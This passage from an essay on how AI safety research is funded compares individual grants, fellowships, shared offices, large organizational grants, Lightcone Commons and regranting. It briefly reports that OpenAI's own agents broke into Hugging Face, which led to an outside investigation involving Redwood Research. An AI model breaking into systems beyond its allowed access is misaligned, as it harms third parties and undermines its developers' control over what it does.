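Open Philanthropy could afford new organizations but had not settled on a policy. A senior programme officer said Open Philanthropy wanted to increase its AI safety spending and would be excited to fund some new organizations, along with academic projects and training grants. But the officer warned that anyone who founded an organization in response might not find it easy to raise money.

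A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) expected the fund to support its existing grantees and more unaffiliated researchers before most new organizations, even if it raised twice as much money. Those additional researchers would include some who fell below the funding bar at the time.

Much of this disagreement was about scale. Hobbhahn's five-person group would cost $500,000 to $1.5 million, and the LTFF gave away about $10 million in 2022. One group would have taken 5–15% of a year's budget, enough for about 13 to 40 grants of the fund's average size at the time. The fund also lacked the staff to evaluate organizations. Its manager could reasonably put individuals first, and Open Philanthropy could reasonably put organizations first, without either believing that the grantees they favored do better research.

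Hobbhahn had in mind engineers with good jobs who would never apply for a solo grant, while the LTFF had to choose among people who had already applied. Neither offered evidence on whether the same researcher would achieve more independently or at an organization.

Hobbhahn's advice would suit both sides. He suggested that two to five people work together for six months on individual funding, then either start an organization or disband. At the low-paid outsider's rate, a trial for four people would cost about $200,000. The funder would learn whether the group worked well together before paying for a permanent organization, and the members would have colleagues from the start.

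### Who could apply in 2024 and 2025

In September 2023 Open Philanthropy had no open application for technical AI safety research, according to its grantmaker in Zhang's session. It still funded some individuals and groups it found in other ways.

By 2025, Open Philanthropy had an open call for technical safety research. Its *Request for Proposals* argued for this research on the grounds that AI might soon be radically transformative and could pursue goals its developers didn't intend. It grouped the topics under five headings, including adversarial machine learning, misbehaviour in language models and model transparency. A heading for alternative approaches left some room for other ideas.

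A call for proposals organized by topic suits people who already work on one of the topics. Someone with an unusual agenda had a better chance with the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), whose managers sometimes backed a researcher despite doubts about the research direction. Open Philanthropy still funded people with no institution mainly through career grants, which don't support long-term work on a researcher's own agenda.

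Open Philanthropy's technical AI safety grants grew quickly. *Technical AI Safety Grantmaking Q+A with Open Philanthropy's Max Nadeau*, a notice for a 2025 recruitment event, lists $40 million for 2024 and a projected total of more than $130 million for 2025. Peter Favaloro, who made these grants, agreed with critics that a shortage of staff had held the programme back for a year or two. But he said that when the team looked for opportunities it was missing, it found surprisingly few excellent projects that were ready for funding.

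Favaloro's finding seems to conflict with Hobbhahn's estimate that there were many times more suitable people than places. They may have been counting different things, because Hobbhahn's estimate would include talented people who had no team or plan and so no project ready for funding. Individual grants and small trial groups could help such people develop a project.

Open Philanthropy could also miss small projects. An employee planned to recommend $5,000 for Arb Research's overview of AI safety in 2024 after reading about it in a post. The project would have qualified for an existing funding call, but the employee worried that potential applicants didn't know how broad the call was. People without an institution or well-connected friends are especially likely to miss such a call.

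The Alignment Project, which UK AISI launched in 2025, uses some of the public money that people had argued about two years earlier. A person with no employer can apply, but the fund usually finds them a sponsoring organization. This is close to the suggestion about professors, except that a sponsor doesn't have to mentor anyone.

The LTFF and Manifund had no such requirement. The LTFF continued to accept applications from individuals, and researchers could post projects on Manifund to seek funding from regrantors or other donors. Both were small. Open Philanthropy gave about 14 times as much as the LTFF to AI safety in 2022 and about 130 times as much in 2025. Its 2025 giving was 44 times that of the LTFF and Manifund combined. The totals come from different compilations, but the gap is much too large for that to explain.

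### Fellowships and shared offices as a compromise

Mentored fellowships can replace the first months of a solo grant, and the mentor sees how a newcomer works before any funder has to decide on longer support. But fellowships end after a few months, and the SERI MATS participants who applied to the LTFF in 2023 still needed money to continue. A successful fellowship can therefore increase the demand for individual grants.

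Fellowships also turn many people away. Hobbhahn saw SERI MATS reject applicants who he thought could contribute. In December 2026, Garg's *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* described several months of mostly unsuccessful applications for short research positions in AI safety. Garg then collected the projects and mentors publicly listed by four programmes (MATS, formerly SERI MATS; SPAR; Pivotal; and AI Safety Camp) to see which research they were backing.

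Applicants to such programmes often choose from their mentors' projects. This protects beginners from spending months on a hopeless idea, but it weakens the argument that funding many individuals produces many separate attempts. If 20 fellows work on variations of five mentors' agendas, one mentor's mistake can spoil several projects. A funder that wants new agendas still needs a way to pay people whose ideas don't match any mentor's interests.

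Shared offices leave researchers freer to choose their topics. Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes*, a 2026 call for proposals, offers money, office space and compute at hubs in San Francisco and Berlin. Applicants can ask for any or all of these. The institute gives priority to projects that build on AI and whose members want to participate actively in a hub in person.

That preference directly addresses isolation, but it disadvantages people who can't move. Richard Möhn spent most of his four years of attempts in southern Japan, and Steven Byrnes became independent partly because he wanted to stay where he lived. People with the fewest colleagues nearby may therefore be the least able to accept a desk in Berlin.

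CEEALAR, the EA Hotel, provides housing and colleagues. It is open all year, and its staff watch how residents work and collaborate. This gives a funder more information than an occasional progress report, though sociable residents may make a better impression than quiet ones who do equally good research.

### Larger bets on organizations

In 2026 the largest known sums went to organizations. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Redwood Research runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. That grant is larger than the combined total of the more than 820 grants the LTFF had made by the time it announced its closure.

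On the illustrative figures, it would also pay for about 360 years of work by low-paid outsiders, or 144 years by employees. But some work needs an organization. In July, OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI then brought in two outside groups to investigate, including Redwood. A company in that position probably wants an established team that can sign agreements, protect confidential data and start at once. Unaffiliated researchers would struggle to offer this, however talented.

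Coefficient Giving helped Redwood get started, according to *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026). In 2023 Redwood's success was less obvious. It had tried to grow quickly and then decided to shrink, which Hobbhahn listed among the possible reasons for funders' caution about new organizations. He thought the caution was a mistake, because Redwood had produced useful research and trained many people. A funder that judged Redwood only by its failed expansion might have missed what it did later.

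Neither one organization's success nor Alexander Turner's grants show whether organizations or individuals are the better choice for funders. But the organization's success does suggest that funders should be as patient with organizations as supporters of individual grants ask them to be with researchers.

FAR, which had hired staff to develop outsiders' research agendas, also received a large grant. Longterm Wiki (2026) lists $28.7 million over three years from September 2025, partly to expand FAR's technical team. At $250,000 per person per year, this would pay for about 38 people. Some of the money could still benefit individuals' ideas if FAR keeps developing outsiders' agendas.

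Coefficient Giving also began to look for founders. Its *Project Tailwind* asks people to launch ambitious initiatives on safety problems that nobody has taken responsibility for. The funder wants founders who will build institutions, much as Hobbhahn had urged three years earlier. The programme officer's uncertainty about new organizations had evidently given way to active recruitment.

The funder's growth explains much of this. Berger (2026) reports in *2025 Letter from the CEO* that Coefficient Giving directed more than $1 billion to all causes in 2025, an increase of over 50%. It still had few people to choose the grants. Hazell (2026) estimates in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* that only 30 to 60 people worldwide choose AI safety grants, and that they will soon direct more than $1 billion a year. Even with 60 people, each would be responsible for about $17 million a year.

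A grantmaker with that much to spend has little time to assess $43,000 stipends. Hazell describes finding founders and designing new grants as part of the job, and argues that Coefficient Giving has a strong record of starting organizations and careers that would not otherwise have existed. He presents this partly as a reason for more people to become grantmakers. But the limit he describes on grantmakers' time would push a funder towards large grants even if individuals and organizations did equally good research.

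### How Lightcone Commons treats individuals

Several donors can share the work of checking small grants through a funding platform. Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong, launched Lightcone Commons in 2026 for anyone giving away at least $100,000 a year. Individuals can apply for funding, and the platform provides fiscal sponsorship if their work counts as charitable. Some of its funders can also pay for work that isn't charitable.

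*Lightcone Commons* expected donors to give $15 million to $25 million in the first round. Jaan Tallinn offered $10 million if others matched it, Dustin Moskovitz planned to give about $5 million, and the LTFF planned to add about $2 million. The platform imported recent applications from the LTFF and Manifund, so someone who had applied for a small individual grant could reach much larger donors without applying again.

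Donors can choose projects themselves or let evaluators choose for them. When two donors want to fund the same project, they share the cost in proportion to their budgets. Suppose one is giving $10 million in total and the other $2 million, and both like a researcher who needs $80,000. The larger donor is willing to see the researcher get up to $60,000, and the smaller one the full amount. They split the first $60,000 five to one and the smaller donor pays the last $20,000, so the larger donor gives $50,000 and the smaller one $30,000.

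Nobody can block a grant that someone else wants to make. This helps researchers with unusual ideas, who need only one enthusiastic supporter rather than a majority. Evaluators can also recommend people who never applied. The evaluators confirmed for the first round included Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, Caleb Parikh of the LTFF and the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz. They disagree about a lot, but they are all well known in the same community, so a researcher outside it may still go unnoticed.

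Paying evaluators could make small grants more attractive to review, but a fee of 2% of the money that follows their recommendations can favor large grants. An evaluator earns $20,000 for every $1 million, whether the million goes to one organization or to about 23 people at the LTFF's historical average. If the organization takes 40 hours to evaluate and each person takes four, the evaluator earns $500 an hour for recommending the organization and about $217 an hour for recommending the individuals. A flat payment for each small grant would reduce this difference.

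The timetable is also hard on people without a salary. Someone who applied by 23 August 2026 could expect an answer around 23 October, but someone who applied a day later would wait until about 23 January. From January 2022 to April 2023, the LTFF's median applicant waited 29 days.

For urgent cases, donors can give selected people budgets they can spend immediately. For example, one of these people might give a researcher $25,000 in September, and the next round might allocate the researcher $80,000. In that case, $25,000 of the $80,000 goes back into the budget, and the researcher receives the other $55,000. If the round allocates the researcher nothing, the budget stays $25,000 smaller unless a donor tops it up.

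This rewards people for spotting good researchers early, but only if later evaluators agree. Someone who wants to keep a large budget may therefore avoid ideas that other evaluators are likely to dislike. The platform encourages donors to make up for this by increasing the budgets of people whose grants turn out well and partly repaying grants that narrowly missed the cut.

By November, Lightcone Commons had decided its first round of grants and published a report on them. Individuals are eligible for grants, but the platform's effect on them depends on how often evaluators choose them.

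The programmes that accept people without an institution now ask for quite different things:

| Programme | What someone with no institution needs | Support besides money |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project | A sponsoring organization, which the fund usually finds | A formal link to the sponsor |
| Manifund | A willing regrantor or other donor | A public page where others can comment |
| Foresight Institute | Preferably, willingness to work at a hub | Office space and compute |
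| Lightcone Commons | Support from a donor or evaluator | Fiscal sponsorship for charitable work |

### The return of regranting

On 23 November, Young (2026) worried in *What concrete mistakes did we/people make around FTX regranting?* that the freewheeling regranting of 2022 might be returning. He set aside the fraud at FTX and asked which mistakes the Future Fund and its community had made, which grants had done the most harm, and what Lightcone Commons could do better.

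Young had heard that some groups of friends put on an act for the people who controlled money. He had also heard at least one story of a regrantor who favoured people they found attractive. These second-hand reports can't show how common such behaviour was, but people can have a reason to impress a regrantor socially if that regrantor can make grants without anyone else's agreement.

Austin Chen of Manifund thought the biggest mistakes were good grants that nobody made. If he is right, stricter checks could make regranting worse by stopping more good grants than bad ones. Nobody in the early comments named a specific research grant that did harm, although people may have been reluctant to accuse anyone in public.

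Chen and Young also discussed safeguards. The Future Fund had kept its regrantors' names private so that money wouldn't distort relationships in the community. Chen respected the reasoning but thought the secrecy might not have worked. Manifund names its regrantors, so outsiders can notice when one of them funds a friend, but people who want grants also know whom to flatter.

Young wanted stricter reporting of conflicts of interest. He suggested, for example, a prediction market on whether each Lightcone evaluator would fail to declare an important conflict. He also wanted the funders themselves investigated, and said he would welcome applications from investigative journalists. Chen suggested a kind of court for the AI safety community that would make its reasoning public and involve much less trouble and expense than an ordinary lawsuit.

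These safeguards would protect researchers as well as donors. An unaffiliated researcher who falls out with a regrantor may lose their entire income and has no HR department to complain to. At an organization, a manager and a board usually stand between the donor and the researcher, though they can have favourites too.

### Money from AI companies' shareholders

The debate may soon concern much larger sums. Semafor's *Tech IPOs set up windfall for effective-altruist philanthropy* (August 2026) reported that expected stock-market listings could bring tens of billions of dollars to causes that effective altruists support. In September, Alexander Berger, the chief executive of Coefficient Giving, predicted that AI wealth would add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. His prediction covered giving to all causes and, as Stan notes, depended on Anthropic and OpenAI completing their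 planned listings.

If 1% of that money went to AI safety, the field would receive $400 million a year, as much as Coefficient Giving's public AI safety grants in 2025. A shortage of money would no longer be a good reason to reject a promising individual. But the shortage of grantmakers that people described in 2023 still existed in 2026, and more money could make it worse. Donors in a hurry would then have even more reason to prefer a few large organizations, unless regrantors or paid evaluators could check many small grants well.

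Part of the money had become more certain by late November. Chen (2026) notes in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* that Anthropic had gone public since he drafted his questions for a strategy summit in October. His first question was how likely the leading AI companies were to lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One of roughly five commenters reported an estimate of 10% from Claude but would have guessed higher.

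Chen suspected that Tallinn, Moskovitz and donors who work at AI companies hold much of their wealth in AI, so their giving could fall all at once. Stan worries that outside scrutiny of AI companies is less independent because it increasingly depends on their value. One of Chen's commenters was less worried about a crash, because slower AI progress might also make safety funding less urgent.

After 2022, funders changed whom they supported mostly because their finances changed. The LTFF raised its bar because it had less money, and Coefficient Giving began recruiting founders while its budget was growing fast. Neither cited a finding that individuals had done better or worse than organizations. Experience had more influence on funders' procedures. For example, Manifund decided to name its regrantors after FTX had kept the names of its own regrantors secret.

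A crash in AI shares would hit people with a single grant hardest, as the end of FTX's money did. A funder that promises someone $99,000 a year for five years can reduce the risk by putting $495,000 in cash or government bonds at the start. This ties up money that could fund other researchers, but it lets the grantee plan five years of work without depending on the price of AI shares.
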